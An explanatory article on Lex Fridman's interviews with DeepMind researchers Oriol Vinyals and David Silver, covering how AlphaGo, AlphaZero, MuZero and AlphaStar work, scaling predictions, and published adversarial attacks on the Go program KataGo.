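# Lex Fridman's interviews with DeepMind researchers Oriol Vinyals and David Silver

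## The two researchers, the three interviews and how AlphaGo worked

Between April 2019 and July 2022, the podcaster Lex Fridman published three long interviews with researchers at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014: two with Oriol Vinyals and one with David Silver. Both men had led projects in which a program learned a game well enough to beat top professionals, and Fridman wanted to know what such programs had to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The interviews are mostly about four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and Japanese chess; AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II; and Gato, a single network that handles text, images, games and a robot arm. AlphaGo came first, and all three interviews refer to it.

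### The episodes

*Oriol Vinyals* (2019), episode 20 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, came out on 29 April. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, had recently beaten a top professional. The interview lasts an hour and 46 minutes.

Episode 86, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* (2020), followed on 3 April 2020 and lasts an hour and 48 minutes. Fridman recorded it before the pandemic, the day after Silver sat on a conference panel with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Two days before the episode appeared, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awarded Silver its Prize in Computing for his game-playing programs, according to the prize's sponsor, Infosys (2020).

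Vinyals returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast on 26 July 2022 for episode 306 (*Oriol Vinyals*, 2022), which runs for two and a quarter hours. He was now DeepMind's research director, and Gato was new. In the podcast's published outline, Gato takes up about 35 minutes and AI sentience 24. AGI is in the episode's full title but takes up only the last few minutes.

Karpathy made the transcripts of all three interviews for *Lexicap* by running the audio through OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. The transcripts misspell names (Vinyals becomes "Ariel Vinales", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton becomes "Rich Saturn") and do not label the speakers, so a reader has to work out from context who is talking.

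### Two careers

Silver studied computer science at Cambridge and then spent five years in the games industry, where he wrote computer opponents by hand. Some of them could beat him, mostly by being faster. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the work came to feel like a string of short-term fixes, so he took a year off to read. He read Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a system by trial and error to take actions that earn as much reward as possible. The ACM later gave Sutton and Barto the 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of the field. Silver asked Sutton to supervise a doctorate on computer Go. Sutton, who had serious cancer, answered that he would be happy to if he was still alive. Sutton recovered, and Silver moved to Alberta, where he built a program that beat him at Go without using a neural network, having learned useful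 patterns of stones by playing against itself.

Vinyals grew up in Spain, where he competed in StarCraft, a strategy game that Blizzard released in 1998. DeepMind's *Life is like a game* describes him as an ex-professional, while he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he played "pseudo professionally". He gave it up when he started university. Later, at Berkeley, he worked on a StarCraft bot called the Overmind, which ran largely on written rules such as "if you have more than three units, attack". At Google Brain, Google's AI laboratory in California, he turned to sequences, which are text, sound and other data that a network takes in or produces one item at a time. His best-known work there is on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network learns to turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. In 2014 he described the Overmind at a joint meeting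 of Google Brain and DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him to come and do it again with learning instead of rules, and Vinyals moved to London in 2016.

### The basic terms, in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the terms both men use. An agent is a system that observes an environment and acts in it. Here it is a program that sees the nine squares and marks one of them. The environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The reward could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses its actions. For each position, it might assign a probability to each empty square. The value function is the part that predicts how much reward is still to come. If it is crosses' turn and crosses can complete a row, the value for crosses should already be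 1, even though the agent hasn't received the reward yet.

One way to get a good policy is imitation learning. The programmer collects games by strong players and adjusts the policy until it predicts their moves. The policy then plays roughly as they do and makes similar mistakes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need such games. Suppose the agent starts by playing at random, and in a hundred games where it opens in the centre, it wins 60, draws 25 and loses 15. Its average reward is 0.45. If opening on an edge averages only 0.2, training should make the centre more likely. These numbers depend on the opponent. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does, and an opening that worked only because of weak replies stops working.

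Silver told Fridman that the RL problem does not strictly require learning. For noughts and crosses, a programmer could write down the best move in every position. Nobody can write such a table for a bigger game, so programmers use a neural network instead. This is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives sensible answers even for positions that did not come up in training.

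### Why Go was hard

Go has few rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Players capture their opponent's stones by completely surrounding them.

Chess programs like Deep Blue look some moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote. In chess, counting the pieces already gives a fairly good estimate of who is ahead. Go has nothing comparable to count, since strong players seldom capture and the two sides usually have about the same number of stones on the board. Who is ahead depends on which territories will have formed some 300 moves later. Good players judge this by a kind of intuition that, Silver said, people had no idea how to put into computers.

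The size of Go added to the difficulty. Silver said the game has about 10^170 positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 lines of play for Go and 10^123 for chess. A million-dollar prize for the first program to beat a professional expired unclaimed in 2000. The strongest program at the time had lost to a nine-year-old who gave it nine free moves.

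The first real advance replaced the formula with random play. To judge a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and averages the results. If Black wins 70 of 100 such playouts, the position probably favours Black. That this works at all is surprising in a game that depends on exact sequences of moves. Silver says this is because random play captures something about everything that could follow from a position.

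In 2006 Rémi Coulom built the idea into Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each possible move, and further branches for the replies. Then it repeats one cycle thousands of times:

1. It walks down the tree from the root, mostly following the moves with the best average result so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried.
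2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game out from there.
4. It carries the result back up, updating the average of every move along the path.

Good moves attract more visits, so their averages become more reliable, and given unlimited time the procedure converges on perfect play. In practice, a program called MoGo reached master level on a small 9 by 9 board, but Silver recalled that no amount of effort got these programs past strong amateur level on the full board.

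### AlphaGo's networks

By then deep neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests, and a Go board resembles a small image. At DeepMind, Silver, Aja Huang and an intern, Chris Maddison, tested whether a network could choose a move from a position without any search. The team had a bet on whether such a network could beat a colleague who played at dan level, the rank of a strong player, and the network won.

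Silver and colleagues built the full program in stages, starting with imitation learning. A 13-layer policy network learned to predict human moves from about 29 million positions, taken from 160,000 online games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. They also trained a cruder policy for playouts, which was right 24% of the time but took two microseconds per move, while the larger network took three milliseconds.

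Next they copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play, against opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions. (Training against only the latest version risks a policy that beats that one opponent and nobody else.) The rule for changing the weights is short:

change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of log p(a|s))

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, the gradient is the direction in which to shift the weights to raise that probability, and z is the final result, +1 or −1. The update therefore makes every move of a won game a little more likely and every move of a lost game a little less likely. This method is crude, since it also rewards bad moves in games that the network happened to win, but these errors average out over more than a million games. After a day of this training, the new network won more than 80% of its games against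 the original.

Silver slightly overstated the early results when he told Fridman that the team's first network, which had learned only from human games, already matched the best tree-search programs. In the Nature paper, that network won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. The network trained through self-play won 85%, still without search.

The team trained the value network last, to predict the winner from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

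### How the search puts them together

AlphaGo's search is Monte Carlo tree search with the networks plugged in at two points. On the way down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The program tries moves with a high P early, and the bonus u shrinks as N grows. A move with P = 0.4 and three visits has the same bonus as an unvisited move with P = 0.1. At the edge of the tree, the program scores the new position once with the value network and once with a fast playout, then averages the scores. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

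Surprisingly, the policy network trained only to imitate human players worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. The value network, however, was more accurate when trained on data from the stronger self-play network. Silver told Fridman that the human games were a way to get going faster, and AlphaZero later supported that view. In AlphaGo itself, though, the human games also improved the search.

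The older technique of playouts also contributed to AlphaGo's strength. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 230 points means that the stronger side wins 79% of the time, full AlphaGo on one machine was rated 2,890. Removing the value network alone lowered the rating to 2,416, and removing playouts alone lowered it to 2,177. The policy network with no search was rated 1,517. Most of AlphaGo's strength came from combining neural networks with search, so these figures do not really support its reputation as a triumph of neural networks over search.

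### The matches and move 37

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, played Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, and Fan Hui, who was well below the world's best players, won two of them.

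In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul and won 4–1. Silver had expected some interest, but by his account 100 million people watched online. In the third game Lee set up a double ko, a pattern of repeating captures that had defeated every earlier Go program, and AlphaGo handled it correctly. Lee won the fourth with a brilliant sequence that AlphaGo had not predicted and that led it into what Silver calls a delusion, a lasting gap in its understanding of a position.

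AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, because higher up they give the opponent too much territory underneath. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game, and that the idea is now ordinary Go knowledge. He considers the move a clear example of a computer being creative.

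The published design helps explain the move. A network that has learned from human games gives an unconventional move a low P, so the search tries it late and rarely. But the bonus on conventional moves keeps shrinking, so the search eventually visits the unconventional one. If the value network, which learned from the results of self-play, scores the resulting positions highly, Q outweighs the low P. One move is weak evidence of creativity in any broad sense, but it is fairly good evidence that a program that started by copying people can choose moves they wouldn't.

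Silver said Lee was the last person to beat AlphaGo; the next version won 60 out of 60 games against strong human players. Blizzard had also noticed AlphaGo and asked DeepMind whether it wanted StarCraft as its next challenge. Vinyals, who had recently arrived in London, flew to California to explain how it might work.

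## The 2019 interview with Vinyals: AlphaStar and the limits of self-play

When Vinyals started working on StarCraft II in 2016, he thought a neural network probably couldn't learn to play the full game. By the time he spoke to Lex Fridman in April 2019, AlphaStar had won ten of its eleven games against professionals. He was proud of the result but cautious about what it proved.

### Why StarCraft is hard

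Vinyals describes StarCraft as a kind of chess in which you build your own pieces and can't see the other side of the board. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, which mine minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, an army, or buildings that unlock better units. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to send scouts. The three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each have their own units. No strategy is best against everything. For example, an army of invisible units wins easily against a player who has built nothing to detect them, but is a poor use of resources against one who has.

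StarCraft also has no turns. The game advances about 22 times a second, or about 13,000 time steps in ten minutes. At each step an agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions, because a command can go to any group of units and target almost any place. Go has about 400, which Vinyals said would not even cover the pixels around one StarCraft unit. He ruled out the kind of search that AlphaGo relies on.

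Fridman asked which of StarCraft's difficulties was the worst, suggesting hidden information, long-term planning and speed, among others. Vinyals chose exploration, the search for actions worth learning from. Workers start mining automatically, so almost any random early command from an untrained agent pulls a worker off its job and makes the player poorer. Good players open a second base early, which requires choosing a worker, walking it to the right spot, constructing the building, waiting for it to finish, and sending more workers over. Random actions will almost never complete those steps in order. When the team tried learning without human games, the agents learned to attack with all their workers. This worked in self-play because their only opponents were also unskilled.

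### How AlphaStar learns

The network's main input is a list of visible units and buildings, with the type, owner, health and position of each. A transformer, the network design that language models also use, relates these items to one another. Another component keeps a memory of the game so far, which helps when, for example, a worker left the enemy base two minutes ago and may have built a second base since. The network outputs a command, the units that should carry it out, a target, and the delay before it next observes the game. Because it observes the game only when it is about to act, a typical game is reduced to 1,000 to 1,500 actions.

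Training started with imitation. Blizzard had released a huge collection of human games, and Vinyals, who had worked on translation, recognized the same problem of predicting what comes next from everything so far. He said the code was almost the same. The team also gave the network the skill rating of the player it was copying, so that they could later choose the level at which it played. At a low rating, it ran a worse economy and clicked less. At a rating of 6,000, close to professional level, it still played like an average amateur or slightly better. It had learned what strong players tend to click next, but had not learned from winning or losing its own games.

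The next stage was reinforcement learning, where Vinyals said that pure self-play "is getting a bit stuck". It finds only some of the strategies that human opponents use. His answer was the AlphaStar League, a population of agents with different styles that play one another, much as people do on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. Some specialise in early surprise attacks, while others build up their economy and are weak at first. An agent that has to beat all of them encounters most of the strategies it will later face from people.

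Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the Nature paper of October 2019, describe a more developed league. Its main agents try to beat everybody. They play about a third of their games against current versions of themselves and most of the rest against saved earlier players, which they meet with

probability of facing B ∝ (1 − chance of beating B)^p

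where p is a positive number that sets how strongly training favours hard opponents. With p = 2, an agent that beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 50% of the time will face the second 25 times as often. It never faces an opponent it always beats. Other agents, called exploiters, exist to find weaknesses. A main exploiter trains against the main agents until it beats them in more than 70% of games. A frozen copy then joins the league, where the main agents have to learn to deal with it, and the exploiter starts again from the imitation policy.

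Small-scale tests in the paper, with Protoss agents on one map, largely support Vinyals on both points. An agent trained without any human data reached 149 on an internal Elo scale, below the game's own "very easy" opponent at 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 1,540. The last agent also used human data during reinforcement learning, through a penalty for straying from the imitation policy and rewards for following openings from human games. The tests used limited training, so they don't rule out learning StarCraft from scratch, as AlphaZero had already done with Go.

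Self-play alone produced an agent rated 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against past versions. But the self-play agent forgot more of what it had learned. Against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, it won 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

### Eleven games

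DeepMind arranged the first match for 12 December 2018, against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg. AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss, so TLO had to play Protoss too. The team had tested its agents against DeepMind's best player, who was rated about 5,000, but TLO was much stronger. Vinyals, who calls himself a pessimist, emailed his colleagues to predict that AlphaStar would lose 0–5, but it won 5–0.

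The team went to a bar to celebrate, where Silver (Vinyals calls him "Dave") suggested inviting a Protoss specialist, about 1,000 rating points stronger. In the rating model that Vinyals and colleagues later used, the stronger player's chance of winning one game is Φ(gap/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 96% for a gap of 1,000. Vinyals thought the specialist, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, would be impossible to beat, and he would have been relieved if AlphaStar had won one game. After another week of training, AlphaStar won this match 5–0 as well, on 19 December.

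AlphaStar played the eleventh game live on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced the results. In the earlier games it had effectively used a zoomed-out view, with details of every visible unit on the map. This time it had to move a camera, as people do, and MaNa won. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that MaNa found a way to exploit the agent's poor handling of its units. The agent had also trained for only seven days.

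Despite Fridman's enthusiasm, Vinyals would not call the system superhuman. He claimed only that a program had beaten a professional for the first time, and said people could certainly beat these agents. They sometimes failed to scout and might have been vulnerable to invisible units. He also pointed out that the professionals had not known what to expect. This was a greater disadvantage than usual because DeepMind drew a different agent from the league for each game, so what MaNa learned about his opponent in one game was of limited use in the next.

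### Did it win by clicking faster?

Good StarCraft players make several hundred actions a minute, while older bots make tens of thousands. A player who can control each unit separately in a fight can beat a larger army, so DeepMind capped AlphaStar's rate using figures from professional play. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, reported that the agent averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

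Averages are a poor guide to this, though, because much of what people do is "spam", repeated clicks that change nothing. Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest moments in the second game came early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in battle, where every action counted. In other matches between professionals, Korzekwa saw nobody clearly exceed 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy.

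The cap allowed this because, by Vinyals's account, it was 600 actions a minute over any five seconds but only 300 over a full minute, so an agent could act slowly and save its actions for a fight. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that the question is harder to settle than many critics thought. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

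In the interview, Vinyals conceded that the cutoff was "probably set a bit too high". He explained that the agents started at a human pace because they had learned by imitation, but nothing in self-play kept them at that pace. Cloaked units gave AlphaStar another advantage. People have to notice a faint shimmer, while the program immediately registered that something invisible was there. Vinyals could not think of a way to simulate the shimmer that everyone would accept.

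One critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, went further and suggested, in an argument reported by Boing Boing, that the agents had copied human spam clicking and could not unlearn it, so DeepMind had to loosen the cap to leave room for useful actions. The later version of AlphaStar counts against this. It was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues found that this limit did not weaken even the agents trained only by imitation.

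The new version also had to use a camera, and it could play all three races. It played anonymously on Battle.net's European server against people who had agreed to take part. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. TLO, who had advised the team and was an author of the paper, said that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. In DeepMind's October 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

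This result is better than the 10–1, though more modest. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that AI had become "essentially superhuman" in StarCraft sooner than expected, but the ratings don't support that description. TLO's rating was about 6,335, higher than any of AlphaStar's. Vinyals had put the best players at around 7,000, and by the rating formula such a player should win about nine games in ten against the Protoss agent. Because the games were anonymous, people also had little chance to study AlphaStar and look for weaknesses, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure.

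### The Turing test

Fridman then asked about Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. Vinyals liked the idea but would not have advised anyone to do a doctorate on it. He borrowed the mathematician Richard Hamming's argument that time travel would be a wonderful problem for physics, but nobody works on it because nobody knows how to start. He had known the steps for StarCraft, imitation first and then a league, but he had no plan for conversation. GPT-2, OpenAI's newest language model, impressed him, but he thought passing the test was still far off and that the "statistical approach" would not get there without a breakthrough. Fridman pointed out that Vinyals had said much the same about StarCraft, and Vinyals agreed that progress can be hard to predict.

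A program passed a version of the Turing test six years later. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Five minutes is a much easier test than the hour over beers Fridman had in mind. Still, Vinyals was wrong about the method, since GPT-4.5, a distant successor of GPT-2, was built largely by scaling up the statistical approach he doubted.

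### Generalisation and AGI

His doubts came from generalisation, which he considered the main problem in deep learning. A neural network may fail on inputs that differ only slightly from its training data. He gave the example of a network trained to sort numbers, which will break when the numbers are too large, whereas a short program will provably sort any list. He called scale boring but effective, and did not believe it would fundamentally solve the problem. He hoped for systems that combined networks with programs. Language models have since learned to write sorting programs on request, so scale turned out to be one way to get that combination.

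Asked what human-level intelligence would take, Vinyals said that people use the term AGI to mean different things. He proposed a narrower goal, a network that can take on new problems without restarting its training and learn them about as fast as a person does. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. AlphaStar was far from this goal. Its training method would work for almost any video game, but the weights it had learned for Protoss were useless even for Terran. The October version had the same limitation, since it used a separately trained network for each race. Vinyals thought the first step towards a meta-learning system could come relatively soon, and imagined one network that could both classify images and produce speech. By the 2022 interview, he could cite Gato as progress towards this.

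### Existential threat

Near the end, Fridman asked whether Vinyals worried, "relative to popular perception", about an existential threat from AI in the near or far future.

Vinyals said he was not concerned about the dangers of AI in the near future, and hoped he wasn't wrong. He hoped the benefits would outweigh the dangers in the long term, but wanted people to keep watch so they could spot problems early enough to prevent harm or change direction. He was more afraid of other, unnamed threats to the planet, though AI was the one he had some power over. He had not contributed to AI safety, but he had begun to read about it and thought there might be something for him to do there.

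Fridman pressed Vinyals a little, saying that AlphaStar was arguably at the cutting edge of what people are afraid of, but then reassured him that the frightening systems were still far away. Vinyals replied that society should prepare for things that could go wrong. His only example was misuse, which he said comes with any technology and which society had handled to some extent before. Neither man raised the possibility that a system might pursue a goal its designers hadn't intended.

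Vinyals gave no reason for his near-term confidence. The rest of the interview suggests one, although he did not state it. A network that can't switch from playing Protoss to playing Terran is unlikely to take over anything soon. He also did not repeat the claim in DeepMind's January announcement that league training might help make AI systems safer by exposing their mistakes before an opponent can.

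The weak point in his answer is the lead time, which only helps if researchers can see roughly what is coming. By his own account, Vinyals expected AlphaStar to lose 0–5 to TLO, and he told Fridman that even six months earlier he would not have predicted how well the agents could play.

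## The 2020 interview with Silver: AlphaZero and intelligence as reward-seeking

Just before the match against Lee Sedol, each member of the AlphaGo team held up fingers to show how many games they expected to win. Silver correctly predicted 4–1. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed a delusion like the one in the fourth game, lasting tens of moves. Otherwise it seemed to play far better than any human. If each game independently has a one-in-five chance of a delusion, and AlphaGo loses every game with a delusion and wins the rest, the most likely score is 4–1, with a probability of 41%, compared with 33% for 5–0.

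Silver's remedy for delusions led to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. It also fitted a view he had held since his student days, that intelligence consists of learning to earn reward.

### Taking the human knowledge out

Silver said delusions had several sources, including the human games, the search and the learning algorithm. He thought the only way to deal with errors in any complex system was to let the system correct them itself. If AlphaGo evaluates a position as winning and then loses, its evaluation was wrong, and more reinforcement learning should fix the error. The same process should also work starting from random play. Silver had this idea on his honeymoon, before the Lee match, but the team was too busy to try it. He thought self-play alone had about an even chance of matching AlphaGo.

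AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, removed the human games. A single network does the work of AlphaGo's policy and value networks, giving each move a probability p and the position a value v. The tree search then produces better move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

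(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move 20% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, the network will rate that move higher next time. The next search then starts from a better guess.

AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Over 40 days of training, it discovered the corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver said professionals now study the new sequences.

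The next step removed design choices specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had trained on all eight rotated and reflected versions of each position, which are equivalent in Go, and the team had tuned its search for the game. AlphaZero used neither the extra versions nor the Go-specific tuning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each game. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90–8, with two draws. Silver told Fridman that the published shogi result came from the first run, with "no tweaking, no twiddling". That is very nearly right, since the only setting that varied was the amount of random exploration,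 which the team scaled to the number of legal moves in each game.

AlphaZero still needed the rules so that its search could work out the position after each move. MuZero instead learns a model of what each move does. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three networks. The first turns a position into an internal list of numbers, the second updates the list after an imagined move, and the third predicts the policy and value from the list. The list doesn't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. Silver saw this as a step towards the real world, where "no one gives us the rules". But looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest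 this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

### The 100–0 prediction

Fridman asked whether fixing some errors might lead to others. Silver said it does, but that the system still improves overall, and he made a testable prediction. He said that if someone ran AlphaZero with more computing power than DeepMind had, it would beat the previous system 100–0. A couple of years later, a still larger version would beat that one 100–0, and this would continue throughout his lifetime.

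This is a demanding prediction. A program that wins each game with probability p wins 100 in a row with probability p^100, so even a 50% chance of one sweep requires p = 99.3%. On the Elo scale, where

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

this is a gap of about 860 points. AlphaGo Zero had an advantage of that size over the version that played Lee. Google DeepMind (2017) rated the two at just over 5,000 and about 3,700. But it rated AlphaGo Master, the version in between, at about 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master only 89–11. AlphaZero then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by just 60–40, a gap of 70 points. These results don't test the prediction, because the programs differed in design as well as in computing power, but they show that a better system can fall well short of a sweep.

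Research on smaller games gives a rough idea of how much more computing power a sweep would take. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, so an 860-point gap would take about 50 times as much compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones notes that the same odds would result if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won.

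The cost is much higher in Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, which covers Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces. If a player's strength is γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), they found that

γ ∝ compute^0.55.

This comes to 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase, so a sweep would take about 8,000 times the compute. A sweep every two years would require compute to grow about sevenfold a year at the Hex rate, but about ninetyfold a year at the Connect Four rate. These games are also far smaller than Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a 2024 paper on four board games, found similar power laws, at least in part, in Oware and checkers.

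Progress in the small games stops once play is nearly perfect. Silver agreed that Go has this limit too, but thought no computer could reach it because the game has far more positions than the universe has atoms (about 10^80). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) partly supports him, since strength relative to a fixed opponent can keep growing in a game without draws. His prediction fits chess less well, as the 72 draws with Stockfish show.

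The steady gains in these experiments make repeated sweeps at Go plausible if computing power grows fast enough. But Silver didn't say how much more computing power the larger system should have, so his prediction is harder to falsify than he suggested. A 90–10 result wouldn't refute it, because the larger system might just need a bigger computer.

### Losing to a weak player

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the weights.

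The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on points when KataGo played without search. A rule against early passing stopped this, so the team trained another attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one cycle of the tree search), a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

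The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it, but people can copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones.

KataGo's mistake looks very similar to the delusions Silver describes. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

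KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found new ring attacks that beat a later version of this defence and two others. For one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

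| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the nine-round defence, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But the networks learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people pick up easily.

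None of this strictly contradicts Silver's guarantee. He told Fridman that self-improvement is certain to reach perfect play if the system has enough capacity, such as an imagined table with an entry for every state of the game. No such table can exist for Go, which by Silver's own comparison has more positions than the universe has atoms. A real network has to treat similar positions alike, so it can be wrong about a whole group of them.

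The results do count against his practical claim that more reinforcement learning is the way to remove delusions. Self-play can correct an error only if a game reaches it and the opponent exploits it. When both players are copies with the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, and the program can keep beating its predecessors without fixing it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness for this reason. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, as Vinyals's team did with the exploiters in the AlphaStar League.

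### Intelligence as the reinforcement learning problem

Silver told Fridman that when he first read Sutton and Barto's textbook, he felt that it described intelligence as he understood it. He distinguished the problem of earning as much reward as possible from the methods for solving it. He thought the problem covers most, if not all, of what people mean by intelligence. Today's reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms are one family of solutions, and he wanted to keep an open mind about whether something better would replace them. But he said that whatever method produced human-level AI would be "a solution to the RL problem".

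This makes the thesis very broad. If a system trained only on human text became generally intelligent, Silver could still say it had solved the RL problem by other means. His thesis is therefore better understood as a proposal for defining and measuring intelligence than as a prediction about which method will produce it.

Fridman objected that people don't seem to pursue a single reward. Silver replied that most of what people call goals, such as picking up an object or persuading someone, are subgoals they set to get something else. He wouldn't speculate on whether humans have one overall goal. But he thought a clearly defined ultimate goal was essential for anyone building an intelligent system, and that going without one would be "an admission of defeat". In Go the goal is easy to define, since the rules determine who won. Silver did not discuss how to define a goal for a system that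 acts in the world, where a designer can easily reward the wrong thing.

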